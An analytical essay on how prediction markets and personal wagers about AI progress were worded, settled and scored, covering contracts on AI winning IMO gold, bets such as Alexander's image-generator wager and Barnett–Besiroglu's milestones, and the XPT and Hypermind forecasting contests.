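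Traders could have found out that one of the two contests, the Grand Challenge, barely existed. Massot (2019), in *Team*, asked what its committee was supposed to do, and Selsam replied that for now it was "just a list of people" who liked the idea and would help develop the rules. In November 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was on that list, told a newcomer in Rute's thread that the challenge was "basically an inactive idea from many years ago". He said Selsam had lost interest after deciding that ordinary-language methods were the way forward. Rute had become less sure of the formal route too, saying in an exchange between Commelin and Rute (2023) that an early language model for mathematics had lowered his confidence from 99% to 80% that the first solutions would be formal. Commelin drew the opposite lesson from ChatGPT's fluent nonsense and would believe a computer's proof only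 if software had verified it.

So Kalshi had named a committee as a verifier even though it had no evident procedure for verifying results. XTX was active, but its competitions were quite different from the olympiad. They asked for whole-number answers without proofs, and in January 2025 the best public score in the second one was 27 out of 50.

### How the contracts settled

| Market | Who decides | Must the AI be public? | Outcome |
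|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2025 | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | Yes, under both contests' rules | Almost certainly No |
| Kalshi, before 2026 | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | Yes, if they apply their own rules | Unconfirmed |
| Manifold, Christiano's bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky | No | Yes |
| Manifold, 2025 problems only | Reliable publications | No | Terms point to Yes |
| Manifold, several olympiads | Market's creator | No | Yes |
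| Manifold, public models only | Market's creator | Yes, before the contest | No |

Polymarket's market appears to have settled as No, judging by the last trades, in which buyers paid up to 99.9 cents for No. They would hardly have paid that much during a serious dispute over the outcome. Kalshi's result is less certain. If neither contest had recognised a winner by the end of the year, as Polymarket's price suggests, Kalshi's rule also leads to No, but Kalshi's staff could have called the case ambiguous instead.

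Who settled the question mattered more than how it was worded. Under the rules of Manifold's market on several olympiads, the AI "must win Gold in that particular Olympiad Competition", which is as literal as Polymarket's phrase and equally impossible for a machine. The creator settled mathematics as Yes anyway, because everyone understood what the question meant.

Adding a release condition also reversed the answer on Manifold. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* settled No on 29 July 2025. The creator relied on the MathArena tests and doubted that clever prompting could get a public model to gold unless the prompt's designer had already seen the solutions. The creator also promised that if somebody found a prompting method that won gold on the 2025 problems, and the same method with the same models did about as well in 2026, every Yes bettor would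 receive twice what they would have won.

### Christiano's definition of a win

By early June 2025 Christiano had posted the terms on which he would concede, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) singled out as thorough. According to the terms quoted on Manifold, he would accept a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. Only complete solutions counted. The AI could generate any number of candidate proofs but had to submit just one. This settled a point that traders were still arguing about on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*. One trader there asked whether a machine could have several attempts when a human gets only one.

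Christiano also explained how he would apply the time limit to incomplete reports. If a company said its system solved problem 4 almost instantly and problem 5 in two hours, but did not say how long it spent failing on problem 6, he would assume that the system split the remaining 4.5 hours equally between the two harder problems. That allows 2.25 hours for each, so he would count the two-hour solution but would reject one that took three hours. If a company gave no running times, would not clarify them, and seemed to have used a very large amount of computing power, he would assume it had gone over the limit.

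He also required the company to fix its system in advance, meaning that the software and computers already existed and someone had chosen which version to run. A company could not run a hundred systems for the full 4.5 hours each and report the one that won, but it could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches within a single attempt. A hundred different companies could also make one attempt each. Anyone who reported within a week of the contest would get the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments, which helped OpenAI because it had announced its result within days. Christiano had also said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

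He commented that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if the wording had let companies attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He thought the probability would have been much higher still if it had allowed any past olympiad at any time.

### The cash market that Manifold cancelled

For a while, Manifold ran "sweepstakes" versions of some markets, using a currency that winners could exchange for cash. It made one for the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, then closed it. When a user asked why, the reply on Manifold was that the criteria were "not really good enough" for a sweepstakes market and that the conversion had been done "in haste". Manifold cancelled the sweepstakes version on 9 December, apparently in 2024, but let the play-money market continue with the same text.

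The text was unclear about the deadline. Christiano had predicted that an AI built before the olympiad would fail, while Yudkowsky had at one point written about the capability existing by the end of 2025. Austin Chen ruled that the end of 2025 applied unless Yudkowsky said otherwise, and that one man's word would be enough even if the other objected. One trader asked what would happen if everybody else agreed that an AI had won gold but neither man made a statement. Yudkowsky commented on Manifold only that he expected the two of them to work it out and hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

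The loosely worded market paid out in line with what happened at the olympiad, and the one with official-looking sources apparently did not. Manifold's traders were lucky that both judges were well informed, followed the news and didn't want to quibble. People with $1 million at stake might still reasonably prefer rules that don't depend on two men's good faith.

### Splitting the price in two

A Yes claim pays only if the event happens and the settlement source recognises it. Write G for an AI reaching a gold-level score. A market is very unlikely to settle Yes without G, so

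price ≈ P(G) × P(settles Yes, given G).

In the spring of 2025, a Manifold trader noticed that prices were about 30% on the real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another trader guessed that the real-money contracts were about an open-source AI. If both crowds thought a gold had a 70% chance, and Manifold was certain to settle Yes after one, then the real-money price implies a chance of 0.30/0.70, or about 43%, that those contracts would settle Yes after a gold.

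Manifold's settlement was not quite certain either. If its traders saw a 95% chance that a gold would settle as Yes, their price implied a 74% chance of gold, and the real-money market's implied chance of a Yes settlement after a gold falls slightly, to 41%. That figure would change much more if the two groups of traders disagreed about the chance of gold, which can't be inferred from the price alone. If the real-money traders gave gold only a 50% chance, their 30% price implied a 60% chance that a gold would settle as Yes. If they gave it 30%, they were ignoring the settlement problem.

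Prices in two small Manifold markets implied that if an AI won gold, there was roughly a one in four chance that it would be a model published before the contest. *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12% in a copy from 4 July 2025, and the market on any AI winning gold in 2025 stood at 52% in its last copy before the result. But only nine people had traded in the first market, and it would also have accepted a model that its makers had only described in detail in a paper.

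The other market, Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won*, points the opposite way. In a copy from July 2025, it gave a 52% chance of a winner before 2026. Winning that prize would by itself have settled Polymarket's contract as Yes, so Polymarket's price should have been at least as high. If Polymarket's price was 30% on a day when Manifold's was 52%, the open-source rule can't explain the gap, and at least one group of traders misjudged the chance of a winner. The 21 people who traded the prize market seem more likely to have been wrong, given how far open models were from winning XTX's easier competitions.

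In hindsight, even 43% looks too high for the real-money contracts. The leading contenders in the spring, AlphaProof and the big companies' language models, were all closed.

### Scoring the two crowds

The settlement problem makes it easy to score such markets wrongly. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* reports that Brier.fyi, a site that compares platforms, gave Manifold a D, and that real-money markets tend to be more accurate than Manifold when both carry the same question. The newsletter's writer thought the grade was harsh because Manifold is well calibrated and covers many more questions. The olympiad contracts could easily be mistaken for a shared question of this kind because their titles were nearly identical.

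If the real-money contract settled No, the prices of 70% on Manifold and 30% on the real-money market each get a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better) against their own settlements. By that measure, the two crowds did equally well. If an analyst treats the contracts as one question and records that an AI won gold, Manifold still gets 0.09 but the real-money crowd gets 0.49. Applying Polymarket's No to both contracts reverses the scores. The analyst's choice of settlement can therefore make either crowd appear far more skilled than the other.

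### Polymarket asks again in 2026

On 12 November 2025, before the first contract had expired, Polymarket opened *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025), with the same wording and two settlement sources. The laboratories had already won gold once by then, so the main uncertainty was whether a win would count.

Traders were surprisingly confident of a Yes. A Yes share cost 78 cents on 25 April 2026, according to Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket. Trades ranged from 57 to 82 cents in April and May, and from 70 to 82 cents in early June. If traders gave an AI a 95% chance of reaching gold, a price of 82 cents implied an 86% chance that Polymarket would then settle Yes, although the same rules had apparently just led to a No. Some buyers may have expected an open model to win the AIMO Prize. Others probably hadn't read the rules.

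Few people were trading. Struct counted 99 traders and $6,000 of trading by June, and one account bought No in seven of the dozen or so most recent trades. The largest of those trades was for 99 shares. In Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, which covers April and May, many trades were for less than $5. Orrery's *The market moved* shows how even a tiny price change can look like news. On 18 May the price rose by half a point to 73 cents, with a listed volume of zero, and an automated note suggested that traders might be reading new information from the Grand Challenge's website.

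The price then collapsed. A copy of the Polymarket page from 23 August 2026 shows 15% at the top and 22% further down, with $10,014 traded in total. According to a machine-written commentary on the page, which may contain errors, several models scored a perfect 42 out of 42 on the July problems, and official graders confirmed two of the scores. If that is even roughly right, P(G) was close to 1 by August, and traders were betting almost entirely on how the market would settle. They gave Yes about one chance in five. The commentary attributes their doubts to no AI having formally entered the contest. It does not mention the open-source rules, which are at least as good a reason to expect a No.

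The price fell from about 80% to 15% over the same summer that AI systems reportedly got full marks, so reading it as a forecast of AI ability would have been misleading. The contract runs until 31 December 2026, so Yes buyers could still win their bets if an open model wins the AIMO Prize by then.

### A bet that nothing would happen

Polymarket also put an olympiad gold into a compound market, "Nothing Ever Happens: AI Edition". The terms are in Struct's *Nothing ever happens AI edition*. Yes would pay only if none of five things happened between 19 September and 31 December 2025:

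- TIME magazine named artificial intelligence its Person of the Year.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 scored above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions.
- An AI won IMO gold.
- An AI scored at least 90% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.
- An AI scored at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

The July golds came two months too early to count, and the deadline fell before the next IMO. When the market opened, the olympiad condition was therefore very unlikely to be met unless one of the two contests recognised a late winner.

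Readers can infer little about any one condition from a price that depends on five. The chance that none happens is at most 1 minus the probability of the most likely condition, and at least 1 minus the sum of all five probabilities. If each had a 2% chance, for example, Yes would be worth between 90 and 98 cents, depending on how much the events tended to occur together. From a price of 90 cents, readers could infer only that traders gave no single condition more than about a 10% chance.

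The compound market drew 1,278 traders and $211,000, and its last trades priced Yes at 99.9 cents, so it almost certainly settled Yes. Wording nearly decided this market as well. In December, TIME named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. People had bet more than $6 million on AI for the cover on Polymarket alone, and 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* describes their anger when both Polymarket and Kalshi ruled that the people who build AI do not count as AI. The opposite ruling, applied to the compound market, would have made its Yes claims worthless. Interest.co.nz reported that the two platforms disagreed on whether bettors who had picked individual industry leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had won.

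## How have wagers between named people turned out?

Two people who bet against each other can write their own settlement rules. Michael Vassar, a former president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, lost a $500 bet that no AI would win olympiad gold by 2026. He made the bet in 2023 with a user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. They borrowed their terms from a Metaculus question but dropped its open-source condition, the kind of rule that apparently cost Yes bettors on Polymarket their money. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to decide the bet if they could not, and the gold-level scores of July 2025 met the terms.

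The table lists this wager and eight others. In each one, the AI side bet on faster progress or against a crash in the industry, and the doubters took the other side. The implied probability is for the AI side winning. The doubters lost the first four bets and are almost certain to lose the fifth. The other four are open.

| Bettors (AI side first) | Made | The AI side wins if | Stakes (AI side first) | Implied probability | Status |
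|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong user v. Michael Vassar | 2023 | An AI wins olympiad gold by 2026 | $500; odds unknown | Unknown | Terms met, July 2025 |
| Scott Alexander v. Vitor | June 2022 | An AI draws three of five scenes correctly by June 2025 | $100 v. $100 | 50% | Doubter lost |
| Tomás B. v. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | 2022 | AI reaches two of seven milestones by 1 January 2026 | $500 v. $500 | 50% | Doubters conceded in 2023 |
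| Nathan Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | 2022 | The same, by 1 January 2030 | $1,500 v. $500 | 75% | Doubters conceded in 2023 |
| Marcus Abramovitch v. Remmelt | About 2025 | The AI market does not crash by the end of 2026 | $25,000 v. $5,000 | 83% | Doubter almost certain to lose |
| Barnett v. Bryan Caplan | January 2023 | An AI gets an A on five of six exams by 30 January 2029 | $500 v. $500 | About 50% | Open |
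| Miles Brundage v. Gary Marcus | December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 v. $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| Besiroglu v. Daniel Litt | March 2025 | AI writes top-journal mathematics papers by 2030 | 1 v. 3 | 25% | Open; Litt expects to lose |
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen v. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | August 2026 | US output per head grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% | Open |

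### Scott Alexander's bet on image generators

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could imitate almost any style, but it often combined the parts of a picture incorrectly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected such mistakes to disappear within a few months of further research. A commenter called Vitor thought the mistakes happened because the system lacked any internal model of the world. He called the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general AI.

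Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, one of the bettors would give five prompts to the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander, and the model would draw ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. One prompt asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder. Because some models refused to draw people, robots could replace the people in the prompts. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge if the bettors disagreed.

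Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test much easier. If the prompts are equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that gets one image in ten completely right has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success on a prompt. Its chance of succeeding on three or more of five prompts, which would have won Alexander the bet, is 77%.

In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory too early, announcing that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional raters check the images. They accepted only the cat, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim.

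In January 2024, Surge's team judged the images again and found that DALL-E 3 had got two of the five scenes right. Prediction-market users had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some of them were furious with Chen. In December 2024, Alexander thought a newer Imagen had got three right, but he could not reach Chen to confirm it. On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, which drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern ruled for Alexander, but had to allow for a yellow tint in the image to count the ball as red.

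Alexander won a bet on a weaker claim than his original one. He had predicted that a model would succeed within a few months, but by Surge's count none had passed after 19 months. Vitor's original claim was also stronger than the one he lost on. He had said that the problem needed something close to general AI, and people still disagree about whether 4o is close to that. 4o also failed a harder prompt, which asked for a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven in one picture. Alexander thinks the remaining gap between AI and people is one of degree. In a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, apparently asked which of his claims anyone had refuted. He wrote that his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not fix made-up facts and poor reasoning.

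### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022 a LessWrong post put the chance that extremely dangerous AI was only three to seven years away above 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study trends in AI, thought this was badly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

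- AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, with one attempt at each.
- AI wins olympiad gold, whether or not its makers release it.
- A laboratory trains one model with over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices.
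- A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people took the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one.

The doubters quickly lost confidence. After a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many needed only a standard formula. Until then, he had relied on other people's descriptions of the test as difficult. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, and by November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had not yet lost under the terms, but he thought any win would be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded in December.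 Both men paid, and nobody had to judge the outcome. One of the winners took the money but reserved the right to return it if AI unexpectedly slowed down.

A few years later, AI systems had met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but there was still no dishwashing robot or nearly faultless Tesla.

Barnett later reviewed the seven conditions and called the bet a bad one even for someone with longer timelines. Random guessing scored 25% on MMLU, and the programming test sometimes accepted incorrect programs. Anyone who extended the existing trend in computing power would have expected a training run large enough to meet the compute condition. He still thought he had been right only about the robot condition. On the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he blamed a careless choice of milestones and timelines that were too long.

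The terms also worked against him, because he would lose if just two of the seven milestones were met. If each had only a 25% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 1 − 0.75⁷ − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶, or about 56%. Someone could therefore doubt every milestone and still be more likely to lose an even bet than win it. In practice, one general advance tends to bring several milestones at once, which lowers that figure. If all seven were always met or missed together, it would be 25%.

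### The bets that are still open

Barnett was already betting on the other side by January 2023, against the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan had given ChatGPT his labour economics midterm and marked it a D. He thought at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he will give an AI of Barnett's choice his six latest midterms by 30 January 2029 and mark its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if five of the grades are A or A-minus, and he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if he thinks an exam or a mark was unfair.

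Three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was an A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that the model had seen his blog post about the exam. He then gave it a midterm for an entirely new course, and reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the highest score in the class.

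Caplan still did not concede, and gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. The bet required As on five out of six exams, so one good result did not settle it. Even an AI that earned an A on 80% of his midterms would win only about 66% of the time. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the first exam himself and also gave it an A, but was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. By February 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

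In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI would not independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a similar cost to human experts. A year later, in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he said that he expected to lose and had misjudged even the models that already existed. His opinion matters more than most bettors' because he is also the judge. Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025) describes the bet more narrowly, as number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, written without detailed mathematical guidance for at most $100,000 of computing each. Manifold traders gave this a 63% chance in April 2026.

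That price predates the strongest evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most took a single prompt and that solutions took about three hours of computing on average. This seems close to what Besiroglu needs. But the number theory result that drew the most excitement, partial progress towards the Riemann Hypothesis, was one of the few that took more than one prompt, and Litt would have to decide whether the extra prompts amounted to guidance. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of the full hypothesis in November. He worked on it with Claude, so it is weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone.

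The same results bear on Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and a panel will decide whether AI can do at least eight. Some are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Three require AI to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage needs at least one of these three to win, even if AI does the other seven tasks. Mathematics may now be his best chance, although the panel would have to count a theorem as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery.

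The largest wager, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), pits the philosopher William MacAskill and two others against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The AI side wins if US output per head, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Measuring from the peak excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If output per head fell by 10% and then rose within a year to 4% above the old peak, annual growth would be nearly 16%, but only the 4% would count. The terms count only human beings as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

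*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between Remmelt and Marcus Abramovitch that is nearly over. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, needs two of three things to happen: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. A later comment on the bet notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both easily passed their thresholds for 2025, and presumably for 2026 too. Only the Nvidia condition could still be met, so Remmelt can't reach two. He would lose even if AI shares collapsed, because all three conditions measure revenue.

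Manifold had markets on two more open wagers in February 2025. Traders gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of beating Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, in a bet on deep learning versus program synthesis. They also gave AI a 63% chance of passing the Turing test, in which a machine must seem human in conversation, under the rules of Mitch Kapor's bet with Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil wins if a machine passes by the end of 2029.

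### What the odds reveal about the bettors

A post called *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%* works out a fair bet between Alice and Bob, who gives the same event 40%. If Alice stakes $100 against the event and Bob stakes $42.86 on it, each expects to gain $14.29. The odds imply a probability of 30%, which neither of them believes. The odds would be the same if Alice's estimate were 5% and Bob's were 55%, so Litt's 3 to 1 could reflect a mild disagreement or a very wide one.

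A person may take such a bet expecting to lose it. When Barnett made the 2030 bet, he said he had a better than even chance of losing. He took it because he stood to win $1,500 and lose $500, so he would profit on average if his chance of winning was above 25%. He and Helm-Burger could therefore both have thought that AI would probably reach two milestones.

In the Marcus–Brundage bet, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, but 54 forecasters put his chance at 17% in January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and they ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both men have promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, and the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. Showing his confidence this way therefore costs Brundage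 less than an ordinary $20,000 bet would.

Long bets are also often poor investments. Helm-Burger could earn at most $500 on his $1,500, a return of a third over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year. One commenter pointed out that an index fund would probably do better, so even people who were certain of winning had reason to refuse. A low number of takers for such an offer is therefore weak evidence of what everyone else believes.

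Bets on human extinction need a further arrangement, because nobody could collect their winnings after it happened. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes the one he used with Yudkowsky in 2017. The optimist pays first, and the pessimist repays the money with a bonus if people are still living on Earth on 1 January 2030. Greg Colbourn later made a similar bet with Caplan. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, another opponent bet him €10,000 that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027.

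The price and deadline of Colbourn's bet are imperfect measures of what he expects. Someone who receives $1,000 now and owes $2,000 in five years is in effect borrowing at about 15% a year. An ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so however likely a pessimist thinks doom is, he should prefer the bet only if he can't borrow for less. When a commenter raised this, Colbourn replied that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% and with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. He also said he would have been more comfortable with a five-year deadline but had accepted 2027 to get the first such bet made.

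### The bets that nobody took

A list of wagers leaves out challenges that no one accepted. In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Two years later, Musk predicted an AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million. Musk does not seem to have accepted either challenge. If he had accepted the second, Marcus would probably have won, giving the doubters the biggest win on the list.

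People who expect fast progress also make offers that go unanswered. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a machine-learning engineer who had moved into AI safety offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. One reader replied to Barnett and Besiroglu's offer and thought he had accepted it, but Barnett said they had never finalised a bet with him. If they had, the doubters would have lost one more bet.

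Agreeing on the wording is often the hardest part of a bet. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a wager that AI would not transform the economy within three years. *zeshen's Shortform* lists some of the conditions, which must all hold for deBoer to win. For instance, unemployment must not exceed 18%, output must stay between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category may lose half its jobs. DeBoer could therefore lose even if he is right that AI changed little. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, thought the jobs condition might be rash, because a tiny sub-category could halve and lose deBoer the bet. Leaving that risk aside, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance and noted that having to meet every condition works against him. Ten independent conditions that are each 95% likely, for example, have about a 60% chance of all holding.

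Reputation usually matters more to bettors than the stake. Barnett worried that losing $1,000 in total would ruin his credibility, and the parties to the growth bet put no money aside because they trust each other to pay. After losing a bet on unemployment to Caplan, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the outcome had become a matter of the bettors' relative status. Readers quote him under Caplan's *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016), and one replied that Cowen had needed only a 9% chance of being right to justify the bet, so he could have shrugged off the loss. People with a following are more likely to write about their wins, as Alexander did at length, than about bets that ended inconclusively.

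### How much four losses prove

Doubters of AI progress have lost all four settled cash bets, or five out of five with the crash bet included. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded two of them, Gwern ruled on one, and Vassar's loss follows from the terms. The sample consists of wagers published on a few English-language blogs and forums, most of which have readers who follow AI closely. Nobody keeps a complete register. The count excludes the extinction bets, which would bias it because nobody would be alive to record a loss for the optimist.

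The doubters' four losses also represent only three separate outcomes. Helm-Burger's bet used the same seven milestones as Tomás B.'s with a later deadline, so the doubters' loss on Tomás B.'s bet guaranteed their loss on Helm-Burger's. If the three outcomes were independent and all the bets were fair and even (the odds of the Vassar bet are unknown), doubters would lose all three 1 time in 8 by chance. The true figure is higher because rapid progress in AI would help the other side in all of them.

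So the record gives only mild support to the view that doubters offered odds that were too generous. It is even less useful for telling apart two forecasters who both thought an event unlikely. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, for example, Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts were 8% and 16%, and each could expect to gain only 0.04 or 0.05 bits of credit by his own estimate. Making one forecaster 20 times as credible as the other takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which would require roughly 90 to 110 independent bets of this kind.

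## Who came closest on questions set in 2022?

Bettors choose their opponents and their questions, so a list of wagers is a poor way to compare groups of forecasters. A tournament gives everyone the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they worked on 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. The organisers wanted to know whether accurate short-term forecasters hold any particular view on the risk of human extinction.

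By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about AI benchmarks on which progress had been faster than most people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | What it involves | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems with free-form answers | 9.3% | 21.4% |
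| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | A gold-level score at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the first three questions, participants forecast the best score that any AI would reach, and for the olympiad they forecast the year of the first gold, each with a range around their best guess. The 9.3% for MATH is therefore presumably the chance that superforecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, the superforecasters' 2.3% on the olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.95 (lower is better) and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. Over all four questions, the superforecasters average 0.82 and the experts 0.58. The experts came closer on every question, but answering 50% throughout would have scored 0.25, better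 than either group.

### The Hypermind contest

Another group of forecasters had already misjudged scores on MATH and MMLU. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH test, set up a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. The contest was open to anyone. Entrants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, with more of the money on the later dates.

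The crowd expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. The crowd also expected 57.1% on MMLU, where AI reached about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the crowd's range. The crowd missed by less on the other two questions. AI did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

The size of the MATH miss depended on chance timing. When the contest opened, the best score was 6.9%. The 50.3% came from Minerva, the Google model that made Matthew Barnett less confident in his seven-milestone bet, and Google published it on the day of the deadline. Had Google published it a day later, the record for June 2022 would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

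Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were simply bad at forecasting. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of 2026 MATH performance, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI. The score AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's range for 2026. Eli Lifland, who entered the Hypermind contest, commented that a better interface might have fixed his MMLU forecast but very probably not his MATH one.

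Steinhardt thought AI researchers would not have done better either. In 2021, the crowd's forecast of over 50% on MATH by 2025 had struck him as surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond any existing system. But none of these researchers had registered a forecast, so the comparison rests on his impression of them.

### A second round on MATH and MMLU

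On 17 July 2022, in the middle of the XPT, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. Metaculus and Hypermind were asking about the same two benchmarks and the same date, so the forecasts can be compared almost directly. Steinhardt (2023) compared them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*. The best MATH score had risen to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his range, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were very similar to his but a little more optimistic, and he judged that the crowd had done slightly better.

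Hypermind did well on MATH, with a narrow range that contained the answer. On MMLU the answer was again far outside the crowd's range. Its forecasters had a month longer than those on Metaculus and could have read Steinhardt's post, where he wrote that their median of 72.5% looked too low. He estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would have given 74.2%. One participant in the contest thought its traders were less informed than other forecasters. They also suspected that a chart of current scores on the site had anchored the traders to low numbers, and wondered whether some of the forecasts were a year old and had not been updated.

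The XPT asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt checked its 2024 forecasts against Metaculus forecasts from August 2023, which could draw on another year of evidence. If a group's range is right, the result should exceed its 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that MMLU would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Overall, he ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT experts, the XPT superforecasters and Hypermind.

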